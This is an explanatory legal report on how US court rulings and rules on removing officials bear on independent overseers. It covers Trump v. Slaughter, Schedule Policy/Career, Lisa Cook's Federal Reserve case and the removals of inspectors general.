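Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. As an example, he cited a 1976 ruling that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may just help Congress legislate. This is the most promising passage in the opinion for technical overseers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the nuclear industry, so its members would almost certainly fail the majority's test. A board that investigates accidents and publishes recommendations might pass, and so might a public body that tests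 AI models but cannot license or fine anyone.

The exception may not protect investigators, because elsewhere in the opinion Roberts called investigative powers, along with prosecutorial ones, "quintessentially executive". The two passages are consistent if investigating to punish is executive and investigating to inform is not, but Roberts did not draw that distinction. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president, so an investigator who works for Congress would have a stronger claim to protection than one inside a government department. Despite the exception, Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to become "purely executive".

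The Court also left open whether its rule covers functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch. Its example was the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their for-cause protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The exception depends on history, because the early Banks of the United States also operated at a distance from presidents. Few technical overseers could cite a similar institution from the 1790s, and the dissenters asked how close the resemblance would have to be. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion that set out these possible exceptions. He would have ended the Federal Reserve's protection too, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

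Another open category is the "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. This category could matter to federal whistleblowers, because they often take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works much like a court. If a president can remove the board's members at will, the people judging his administration's dismissals will depend on him for their own jobs. Sotomayor asked whether the board would count as a court for this purpose, and the majority did not answer.

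The majority did not explicitly address inferior officers either. The head of a testing office within a department, who answers to its secretary, may well be one. Older rulings support protecting such officers. In 1886 the Court held that Congress could protect inferior officers appointed by the head of a department, and *Morrison* upheld protection for the independent counsel. But Roberts quoted Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the president down to "the lowest officers", and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the logic of his argument extended to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether a president could now dismiss such an officer directly instead of going through the department head.

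Career civil servants are probably safer than inferior officers, but the ruling does not mention them as an exception. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language about removing subordinates at will was "extraordinarily broad", although other precedents still protect federal workers.

### What Congress can still do

A fixed term alone will not protect a US overseer from dismissal at will. The tribunal that ruled for José Bustani, the ousted head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, treated his fixed term as a protection in itself. Roberts, by contrast, concluded that Congress may set a term of years for US executive officers but the president can end it early. The president removed Slaughter from the FTC even though she had started a new seven-year term in 2024.

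The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. Each would affect an overseer differently from a regulator.

- *Quorum rules.* Congress can require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, as it does for the National Transportation Safety Board. A president who empties a regulatory commission then loses the use of its powers. But a president who wants an investigation to stop might be glad to see a safety board without a quorum.
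- *Supermajority votes.* On a commission divided between the parties, a decision would need at least one vote from the minority. This could prevent a president's allies from approving a misleading report, but it would also make it easier for them to block an honest one. And if the rule counts only the members still in office, the president can defeat it by dismissing the minority.
- *Senate consent.* Senators can refuse to confirm a replacement, and Congress can require their consent for inferior officers as well. That makes it harder to install a loyalist, but it does nothing for the person who has just lost the job.
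- *Procedural duties.* Congress can prescribe how an agency must go about its work. A duty to publish test results by a set date would bind a successor too, so removing the overseer would do less to hide the findings.
- *Moving or withdrawing powers.* Congress can abolish an agency, split it up or take back its authority. It could separate the investigators from the enforcers, which might bring the investigators closer to the "investigative and informative" exception.

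Procedural duties look the most useful for technical overseers, because they protect the findings whoever holds the post. Splitting off investigators is riskier, because they would give up enforcement power in exchange for a protection that the courts might still refuse to recognise.

All of these changes need legislation. Gorsuch pointed out that a president who cares about his own authority will probably veto any attempt to reduce it. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take back powers it gave away by simple majorities.

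### Career staff and Schedule Policy/Career

Most people who test, inspect and audit for the US government are career staff, not commissioners. After a qualifying period, most federal employees have a right to notice before dismissal and can appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board. As the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, those rights do not cover jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character".

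In 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for career jobs that he thought fitted that description. Joe Biden abolished it, and Trump restored it as Schedule Policy/Career on the first day of his second term. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026. Employees in the schedule keep their career status but have no right to notice or a hearing before removal. The rule also cancelled a 2024 regulation that had let staff appeal if an agency reclassified them against their will.

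Employees in the new schedule also fall outside the statute that bars retaliation against federal whistleblowers. They therefore probably could not hold their agencies to the clear-and-convincing standard of proof that was available to Robert Whitmore, the workplace-injury specialist.

The category could include a lot of technical work. The government interprets the statutory phrase to cover people who view, circulate or otherwise work with proposed regulations and guidance, and the final rule does not define the phrase. An engineer who comments on a draft safety standard could fit that description.

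The White House says the schedule will improve accountability (Hunt, 2026, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*). Trump argued in his order that agencies must be able to remove poor performers from influential jobs without long delays or lawsuits. Whitmore's two years on paid leave show that the delays are real. But in removing obstacles to justified dismissals, the schedule also removes the safeguards against dishonest ones.

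In early June 2026, Trump moved close to 8,000 workers into the schedule, as Bogardus reported in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (2026). Agencies had one week to make the change, according to Wagner's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026). The February rule anticipated tens of thousands of positions, so more transfers may follow.

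It is hard to tell how many of the 8,000 are technical overseers. Wagner's *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (2026) described the public documentation as scant, and reported that the lawmakers asked for details in July. Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026) reported that by August the department was looking for more jobs to convert. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, found that other agencies were advertising vacancies as already in the schedule or planned for it, according to Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026).

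The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and an association of current and retired federal employees sued in February 2025 and updated their case three weeks after the June order. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote the exclusion for political appointees and that presidents cannot use it to strip career staff of protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. Unions have filed separate challenges.

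An older ruling may help the plaintiffs. In *NTEU v. Horner*, a federal appeals court held that the personnel office had acted arbitrarily when it took jobs out of the ordinary civil service without supporting its claim that the change was needed. But the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions does not apply to presidents, and under the 2026 rule the president moves the jobs himself. The plaintiffs may therefore have to show that Trump exceeded his powers, which is harder than showing that an agency gave poor reasons.

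If they succeed, the government can still make a constitutional argument. The February rule already claimed that civil service protections conflict with the president's powers when they cover inferior officers with substantial authority over policy or administration. *Slaughter* strengthens that claim but helps the government less against ordinary employees, whom the rule itself distinguished from officers. A laboratory analyst who runs tests and reports the results would be much better placed to resist the argument than a division head who decides how the agency responds.

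## What must a president show to remove a Federal Reserve governor for cause?

Under the *Slaughter* rule, a president can dismiss senior executive officers at will. The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Its governors set monetary policy and supervise banks, so they are only partly technical overseers. But when Donald Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook, the Supreme Court had to explain how for-cause protection works in practice.

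The Court has only partly answered this question. A president needs a substantial reason that bears on the governor's fitness for the post, and must let the governor answer the charges before the removal takes effect. No court has yet decided whether the accusation against Cook is true, or whether it would justify removal if it were.

### The accusation and the lawsuit

Cook joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates parts of the mortgage market, publicly posted a letter to the attorney general in which he accused Cook of fraud on two mortgages she took out in 2021, before she joined the board. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas gave the details in his dissent in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). On 18 June 2021 Cook borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan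 and stated that it would be her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later she borrowed $540,000 for a property in Georgia and made the same statement about it. Loans on a principal residence often carry lower interest rates, and lying to get one can be a federal crime.

Less than 30 minutes after Pulte's post, Trump wrote that Cook "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter. He wrote that she "may have made false statements", that he no longer had confidence in her integrity, and that her conduct showed at least gross negligence. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

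Cook denies committing fraud and says Trump wanted her out because she would not give in to political pressure over interest rates. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s Attempt to Fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* describes Trump's aggressive campaign for lower rates, which gives her account some support. Trump says the public must be able to trust the people who regulate banks. He may have both believed the accusation and welcomed it. The speed of his first post suggests he did not look hard at the evidence, although Pulte's letter was a week old by then and Trump may already have seen it.

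Prosecutors had not charged Cook by the time the Supreme Court ruled. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reported no sign that a criminal investigation was moving forward. The justices did not have the mortgage documents.

Cook sued three days after the letter. On 9 September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ordered the board to let Cook stay in office while the case continued. Cobb reasoned that "cause" covered only conduct in office and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. The appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the order, with the majority relying only on due process. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, arguing that a public office is not the holder's property and that fraud is "an excellent reason for removal".

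The government then went to the Supreme Court, which ruled for Cook by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts again wrote the majority opinion, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*.

### What counts as cause

Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves for 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". The government argued that this wording lets the president decide what counts as cause, without court review. Roberts agreed that, apart from impeachment, only the president can decide to remove a governor, but held that courts decide which reasons the Act permits. The government had weakened its position by accepting that a court could intervene if a president gave no cause at all, because a court must decide what "cause" means before it can tell whether a president has given one.

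The two sides proposed very different meanings, and the majority accepted neither.

| | Government | Cook | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as cause | Any concern about conduct, ability, fitness or competence | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or ineligibility for the post | A substantial reason, judged partly by its seriousness and its connection to the governor's duties |
| Disagreement over policy | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
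| Private conduct before taking office | Can be enough | Never enough | Not ruled out |

Cook took her list of grounds for removal from the usual wording of other agencies' statutes. Roberts saw no sign that Congress had meant to apply that list to a law that requires only "cause". Thomas went further and called bare "cause" the weakest protection available, citing a 2021 ruling that treated it as weaker than the longer wording. On his reading, a president could remove a governor even for slovenliness or bad habits.

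Roberts instead looked to nineteenth- and early twentieth-century court decisions on the dismissal of public officers. He drew from them the question of whether the stated cause shows that someone is unfit for the post, or whether the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement. Without a substantial threshold, he wrote, any misstep, "past or present", could become "a ready pretext" for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind.

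This brings the definition of cause close to a test for pretext. Roberts repeated a line from the 2019 census ruling, that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". But he called the courts' review deferential, and he did not say who would have to prove an improper motive, or to what standard. Thomas would have had courts presume that the president's reasons were valid and his facts correct, which would make pretext almost impossible to expose.

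Judge Cobb's rule about conduct in office would have settled the matter in Cook's favour, because both mortgages came before her appointment. The rule would stop overseers' opponents from looking for grounds for removal in old loan forms and tax returns, but it would also protect an official whose serious crime came to light only after Senate confirmation. Justice Samuel Alito understood the majority to have rejected Cobb's rule, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that the majority had left mortgage fraud open as a possible cause.

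Under the majority's test, much depends on whether Cook deliberately deceived a lender or made a mistake on a form. Deliberate deceit would be a serious offence and clearly relevant to a job regulating banks, while a mistake looks like the sort of misstep Roberts was worried about. In his letter, Trump offered gross negligence as an alternative to deceit, but negligence in a private mortgage would be a much weaker ground.

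### Notice and a chance to answer

Trump had dismissed Cook without hearing her side, so the majority did not need to choose between those possibilities. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention notice or a hearing, but Roberts found a requirement for them in *Reagan v. United States* (1901) and *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903).

The president had removed Shurtleff, an appraiser, without giving a reason. The statute listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. Shurtleff lost his case because he had no fixed term and the statute did not clearly prevent the president from removing him on other grounds. But the Court said that "notice and hearing are essential" where the law specifies the causes of removal or where the term is "for a fixed period". Congress created the Federal Reserve ten years later and gave its governors fixed terms with removal only for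 cause. Roberts concluded that Congress had legislated with this rule in mind.

The rule requires little of a president, who must give the governor some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The exchange can take place entirely in writing, without a trial or a meeting with the president. The government argued that Trump's social media post had given Cook notice. Roberts pointed out that in the post Trump told her to resign, linked to a news article and did not invite a reply.

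Thomas had a reasonable objection. The rule comes from one sentence, in two cases that the dismissed officials lost, and Congress knew how to require a hearing when it wanted one. In July 1935 it allowed members of the National Labor Relations Board to be removed only "upon notice and hearing". The next month it restored the Federal Reserve's for-cause rule, which it had accidentally dropped in 1933, without mentioning notice or a hearing. Some state courts of the period had also held that an official removable for cause had no right to a hearing.

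Roberts answered that Congress often spells out what the law already requires. The government had also conceded that a statute listing specific causes carries an unwritten right to a hearing, because *Shurtleff* recognised one. The same sentence of *Shurtleff* extends that right to fixed-term offices, so the government had no good way to accept half of the sentence and reject the rest.

Roberts added in a footnote that the right does not extend to the hundreds of federal officials who serve fixed terms but have no protection from removal.

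### Keeping the post during the lawsuit

The government's last argument was that a court cannot order interim reinstatement, which would put a dismissed governor back in office while the case continues. On this view, even if the president had broken the law, the governor would have to wait and perhaps collect back pay. Roberts replied that historical courts of equity, which could issue injunctions, did not finally decide who was entitled to an office but did protect the person occupying it until another court decided.

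Thomas read the old cases as forbidding any such order, temporary or permanent. He wrote that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. The majority was more concerned that, without an injunction, a president could dismiss a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out of office for years during the litigation.

The Court had taken a different approach in *Trump v. Wilcox* on 22 May 2025, when it suspended orders reinstating Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board. It said that both boards probably exercised considerable executive power. It thought that letting a dismissed officer keep using that power would harm the government more than keeping the officer out would harm the officer. It also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements.

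Much of the difference comes from the officials' chances of winning. Wilcox and Harris depended on statutory protections that the Court already doubted, while the government did not challenge the validity of Cook's protection. The majority thought the government would probably lose against Cook, so it did not have to compare the harm to each side. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson compared the harms in a separate opinion and found that the government had identified no injury beyond the president not getting his way. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Wilcox*, and the majority did not adopt it.

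The Court let Cook stay, and it also let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, keep her post during her lawsuit. It did not rule on whether Perlmutter's removal was legal.

### The complaints about how the Court handled the case

Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, thought the justices should have issued a short order in autumn 2025 on the two grounds Judge Cobb had used. He would have decided both against Cook. Instead, he wrote, the Court halted proceedings in the lower courts for nine months and then answered a series of difficult questions with almost no evidence. He has a point about the delay, because a trial judge could have used that time to find out what Cook had signed and why.

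Cobb's injunction barred the board from removing Cook "on the basis of the grounds stated" in Trump's letter, which were mortgage fraud. Barrett noticed that, read literally, the order would stop Trump from using that ground even after a full hearing. The majority read it more narrowly, as blocking only the August 2025 dismissal, and said Trump was free to try again.

### The second attempt

Trump called the decision "strictly procedural" and promised to continue. By 7 August 2026 the White House had demanded a response from Cook, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). In October he set up a committee to investigate her and wrote that she "shall" attend a hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026).

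The White House calls the panel a "committee of inquiry". Roberts had used that phrase for the body President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials, an example of a more formal process than the law requires. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) names the three members: Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. On 3 November the administration warned her that the committee might draw adverse inferences if she did not attend.

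Two weeks later her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, released a letter refusing to take part. He called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

Formally, the White House is offering Cook more than the Supreme Court requires. But all three members work for, or owe their positions to, a president who called for her resignation on the day the accusation became public. The tribunal that heard José Bustani's case said that an accused director-general must be able to answer before an independent body, but Roberts did not require one. Cook's refusal is therefore risky, because judges may later decide that she had her chance to respond and did not take it. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to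 decide the questions they have so far avoided: what she did, whether it amounts to cause, and how much weight to give the president's findings.

### The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell

Trump also wanted lower rates from Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until May 2026. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for evidence in a criminal investigation. He said the department had threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about renovating the Federal Reserve's buildings. He called the testimony and the renovation pretexts, and said the real reason was his refusal to set rates as the president wished.

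In March James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, threw out the subpoenas. He found that their main purpose was to press Powell to lower rates or resign, and that prosecutors had offered essentially no evidence of a crime. Prosecutors closed the inquiry in April.

Boasberg could rule on motive directly because a grand jury subpoena issued for an improper purpose is invalid, while the justices in Cook's case did not need to rule on it. Senate pressure may also have mattered. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had said he would oppose any Federal Reserve nominee until the Powell matter was resolved, and Trump needed the Senate to confirm Powell's successor.

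For-cause protection would not have stopped this inquiry, because prosecutors can investigate an official whether or not the president has cause to remove them. An inquiry can frighten an official into resigning, and an indictment could give a president the missing cause for removal.

### Which protections worked, and for whom

Interim reinstatement has helped Cook most, letting her keep her vote for more than a year after Trump tried to dismiss her. Bustani, by contrast, won his case long after another director-general had taken over. The right to notice has forced Trump to start again and given Cook time, but he still chooses who hears her answer. The threshold for cause remains untested.

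Even for this limited success, Cook's legal and security costs came to more than $1.3 million, according to a NOTUS report on her financial disclosure for 2025. The head of a small testing body might have to give up much sooner.

Some of the protection applies only to the Federal Reserve. The majority upheld the for-cause rule by analogy with the early Banks of the United States. Thomas objected that those banks regulated nobody, and that the designers of the Federal Reserve had copied the German Reichsbank. Barrett thought the early banks differed from the Federal Reserve more than Roberts admitted, and asked how history could support both a categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it. These criticisms are serious, and the parties had not argued the point because the government accepted that the rule was constitutional. Roberts also tied the "substantial threshold" to the Federal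 Reserve's status, so the word "cause" in another agency's statute might protect its head less.

The rules on notice and interim reinstatement have a broader basis because they come from general law on public offices. They could help the head of a body that only investigates and reports, if the courts decide that Congress may give such a person for-cause protection. They do not offer similar help to a regulator who lost that protection under *Slaughter*, because an official whom the president may dismiss without cause has no charges to answer.

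## Did notice-and-reasons rules protect inspectors general?

Lisa Cook's right to notice means the president must tell her the charges and let her answer. A president may, by contrast, remove an inspector general without cause, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

The rule forced presidents to explain some removals and may have discouraged others. It did not stop Donald Trump from dismissing 17 inspectors general on one day in January 2025 without telling Congress. A federal judge concluded that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate any of them.

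Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments to detect waste, fraud and abuse. The president appoints those at the main departments, with the Senate's consent, and the heads of many smaller bodies appoint their own. They report to the agency head and to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025).

### Why Congress asked for reasons instead of cause

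Congress nearly left the president's duty to give reasons for removing an inspector general out of the Inspector General Act of 1978. An early House draft included the duty, but the Justice Department objected that even this would improperly restrict the president's removal power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020). The House then dropped the duty and proposed that the head of Congress's audit office investigate each removal. The Senate restored the duty, and the House agreed. The Senate committee wrote that it was not requiring "cause", but that it expected a better justification than wanting to remove someone whose work "embarrasses the executive".

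The law was still new when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on his first day in office, 20 January 1981. Senior members of both parties on the responsible House committee complained, and he renominated five of those he had removed. The committee's chair, L. H. Fountain, said the worst damage came from the impression that inspectors were like political appointees, who expect to leave with each administration. For the next 44 years, new presidents kept the inspectors they inherited.

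In October 2007 the House voted to allow the removal of inspectors general only for specific causes. Representative Jim Cooper's proposal included permanent incapacity among them, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Lessons Learned from Obama's Removal of CNCS Inspector General*. Critics feared that so much protection would isolate an inspector from the agency head and the rest of the agency. In the final Act, passed in 2008, Congress settled for requiring presidents to give their reasons 30 days before a removal instead of at the time.

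The critics had a point, because inspectors depend on colleagues for records and candour. But inspectors without for-cause protection can also become isolated. Joseph Cuffari, who had no such protection, told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security was keeping records from him.

### Gerald Walpin and the meaning of a reason

The 30-day rule was first tested in June 2009, when the White House moved to remove Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which oversees the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services* (Henderson, 2011) describes his removal. Norman Eisen, a White House lawyer, called Walpin and gave him an hour to resign or lose the job. When Walpin asked why, Eisen said it was "time to move on". The same day, the White House put Walpin on paid leave and cut off his access to his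 office, staff and email. The next day, Barack Obama told Congress that he would remove Walpin in 30 days because he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in him.

Walpin had investigated a supporter of Obama, and Republicans suspected that this was the real reason he was fired. In the House Oversight Committee's *The Firing of the Inspector General*, Representative Darrell Issa complained of "the appearance of cronyism stopping a serious investigation".

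Senators from both parties asked for a fuller explanation, and the White House gave one within about a week. Eisen wrote that the corporation's bipartisan board had unanimously requested a review of Walpin after a meeting at which he seemed "confused, disoriented, unable to answer questions". Eisen also cited Walpin's absences from headquarters and a federal prosecutor's complaint about his conduct. The Washington Times (2009) reported that several lawmakers who had been worried now seemed satisfied. Walpin said the White House was attacking him for doing his job.

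Walpin asked the courts to reinstate him through a writ of mandamus, which courts grant only when an official has failed to perform a clear legal duty. In January 2011 a federal appeals court refused. The judges held that paid leave was not removal, because the Act delayed an inspector's departure but gave no right to keep working during the wait. They also held that lost confidence was a sufficient reason, since the Act did not clearly require more detail.

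The Washington Examiner's headline *Gerald Walpin loses appeal; court guts protections for agency watchdogs* (2011) is fair about the law. After the ruling, a president could remove an inspector general from the building at once and give Congress a reason that nobody could check. But the notice had still done some good, because it gave senators an occasion to demand specific reasons, which they got while Walpin was formally still in office.

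### Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick

When Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, in April 2020, he used almost the same words as Obama had. He wrote to Congress that it was "vital" to have confidence in inspectors general, and "that is no longer the case with regard to this inspector general".

Atkinson had received a whistleblower's complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. He judged it urgent and credible, so the law required him to disclose it to Congress. The House later impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him. *Trump suggests firing watchdog was payback for impeachment* (Jalonick, Freking and Riechmann, 2020) reports that the day after the removal letter, Trump told reporters that Atkinson "took a fake report and he took it to Congress". It adds that the complaint was not fake and that the partial transcript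 Trump released largely supported it.

The letter was too vague for Congress to learn why Trump removed Atkinson. It was not exactly a pretext, because Trump probably had lost confidence in him. Trump revealed his motive voluntarily, and the Act did not make that motive unlawful.

Six weeks later Trump removed Steve Linick, the inspector general of the State Department, and again cited lost confidence. State Department officials testified that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had asked Trump to remove Linick, according to PBS NewsHour's *State denies improper inspector general firing, defends Saudi arms sales* (2020). Brian Bulatao, an under-secretary and longtime friend of Pompeo, gave a more specific reason. He accused Linick of poorly investigating the leak of a draft report critical of the US envoy on Iran, according to Roll Call's *Democrats accuse Pompeo allies of cover up over IG firing*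 (2020).

Democrats suspected a cover-up because Linick's office was examining whether Pompeo had used staff for personal errands and how he had used an emergency declaration to bypass Congress on about $8 billion in arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia. Linick testified that Bulatao "tried to bully" him, including by telling him not to investigate the declaration (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Excerpts from Joint Transcribed Interview*, 2020). The department denied that the removal was improper.

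Later disclosures weakened the explanation about the leak. The Pentagon's inspector general had looked into the leak and "found no evidence" that Linick's staff had discussed the report with the press, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Engel, Maloney, Menendez, Connolly and Castro Release Transcript of Interview*. Linick had told the department about this finding about two months before he was removed, according to The Hill's *Inspector general fired over leaks had been cleared of wrongdoing before ouster*.

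The department answered with new accusations in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2020). It alleged that Linick might have picked an investigator with a conflict of interest, and that he had withheld the resulting report, which noted his own apparent breach of email policy. Linick could have passed on the main finding while withholding the report, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. But the department said it had learned of these matters only in June, so they cannot have been the reason for his removal in May.

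Linick's staff finished both inquiries into Pompeo. In August 2020 they found that he had acted within his legal authority over the arms sales (Finnegan, 2020, *Pompeo says 'full' vindication, but watchdog report finds fault*). They also found that the department had not fully assessed or reduced the risk to civilians.

The second report, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations of Misuse of Department of State Resources* (2021), identified more than 100 requests to staff that broke ethics rules or raised questions about the use of government resources. The requests included pet care and mailing the Pompeos' personal Christmas cards. Pompeo said a family friend on his staff was simply helping out, and his side suggested the report might be politically motivated. Investigators asked to interview him in September 2020, but he did not sit down with them until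 23 December. The report came out in April 2021, after he had left office.

Nobody has proved that Pompeo wanted Linick removed because of these inquiries. If he did, the removal failed to suppress them, more because of the career staff than because of the notice rule.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Trump also replaced two acting inspectors general in the spring of 2020, and the notice rule did not cover acting inspectors. At the Department of Transportation, he chose Howard Elliott, who also headed the pipeline safety agency, part of the department he would now inspect.

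Congress tightened the Act in 2022. Most of the changes dealt with something a president had already done.

| What presidents had done | The rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Given lost confidence as the only reason | The president must send Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", 30 days before a removal |
| Put inspectors on leave at once | In most cases the president must give Congress 15 days' notice before imposing leave. The president cannot impose it during the 30-day wait without finding that the inspector may threaten employees or the government's interests |
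| Brought in an agency official as acting inspector | The inspector's deputy takes over, unless the president gives 30 days' notice and reasons for choosing someone else from an inspector general's office |
| Removed inspectors in the middle of investigations | The acting inspector must tell Congress within 15 days what work was under way |

Joe Biden followed the new procedure in March 2024, when he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. He gave more information than earlier presidents had, including details of an open misconduct investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had also objected to the thin explanations for Walpin and Atkinson, said the information was not enough.

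Dickman's case shows that the rule requires little of a president who has a genuine reason for a removal. Biden did not have to prove misconduct or wait for the investigation to end. For-cause protection might have required both, and the wait could have been long because the inspectors' own disciplinary committee is very slow.

These rules cover removal, transfer and leave, but they don't stop a department from weakening an inspector by cutting staff or funds, as Cuffari and the British borders inspector David Neal both complained. The inspectors' coordinating council, which represents inspectors collectively, is vulnerable in the same way. Its Integrity Committee investigates complaints against inspectors. If the council had less money, the committee would probably work even more slowly, and presidents would have a better excuse for acting without it.

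### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the White House sent 17 inspectors general identical two-sentence dismissal emails, giving "changing priorities" as the reason. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that the dismissals covered all but two of the inspectors at cabinet agencies. Agency heads then cut off the dismissed inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Hannibal "Mike" Ware, who chaired the coordinating council and was one of the 17, replied the same day that the emails were not "legally sufficient" to dismiss them.

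Cuffari kept his job, although a committee of his peers had upheld serious allegations against him the year before, so the White House was not simply removing inspectors with poor records. Its motive is otherwise hard to infer, because the president removed 17 inspectors with the same email. Reporters can look at what a single fired inspector was investigating, but with 17, the reason could have been any one of their investigations or something unrelated to them.

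Eight of the inspectors, including those for the Departments of Defense, State, and Health and Human Services, sued in February for reinstatement and back pay. The government argued that the Act intruded on the president's constitutional powers.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, because he had neither notified Congress in advance nor given it any rationale, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She wrote that the inspectors "deserved better from their government", but to get an injunction they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later judgment could not put right. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Reyes held that losing those 30 days of work was not irreparable harm.

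Cook's case shows why the difference between notice and cause matters. She had years left in her term, and the government had to show cause to remove her. The inspectors could win at most another month in office, and this became a reason not to enforce their protection.

Reyes's reasoning is sound if only the inspectors' own loss counts. But Congress wanted the 30 days' notice largely so that its members could object to a removal and find out what would happen to open investigations. Back pay cannot restore that opportunity. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors, but no member of Congress was a plaintiff.

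Reyes left back pay undecided and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that ruling in June 2026, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and to attend a conference with her in late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no appeal on the docket as of 22 July 2026, when the inspectors had been out of office for 18 months.

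*Slaughter* helps the government argue that if Congress may not limit a president's reasons for removing executive officials, it may not make him wait either. The duty to give reasons looks safer than the 30-day wait, because a president can explain a removal without delaying it.

Even if the inspectors win, they may get only money. A federal judge in Manhattan granted back pay to the prosecutor Maurene Comey after finding that the administration had fired her unlawfully, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. The inspectors might get less than she did, since the government can argue that it would have lawfully removed them a month later anyway.

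Between March and May 2025, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs. In June, the nominations of Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs and Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at Labor moved forward. By then, those two posts had gone more than four months without a Senate-confirmed inspector general, far longer than the notice period Trump had skipped. The plaintiffs asked Reyes to rule quickly because Mason's nomination was advancing. The 2022 limits apply only to acting inspectors general, so they did not restrict whom Trump could nominate to the permanent posts.

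### Did the political price deter presidents?

Supporters of notice-and-reasons rules argue that they deter removals through political pressure. A president who has to explain a removal in advance gives opponents a month to fight it, and may decide that removing the inspector is not worth the conflict. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that the rule had "arguably had success" as a deterrent, since removals had been infrequent. It later counted only four people whom presidents had removed under the 30-day rule before 2025: Walpin, Atkinson, Linick and Dickman.

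That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The custom of keeping inspectors general when administrations change grew out of the reaction to Reagan's dismissals, long before Congress required advance notice. The number of removals may also have been low because some presidents did not want to remove anyone, or because some inspectors avoided trouble by being cautious.

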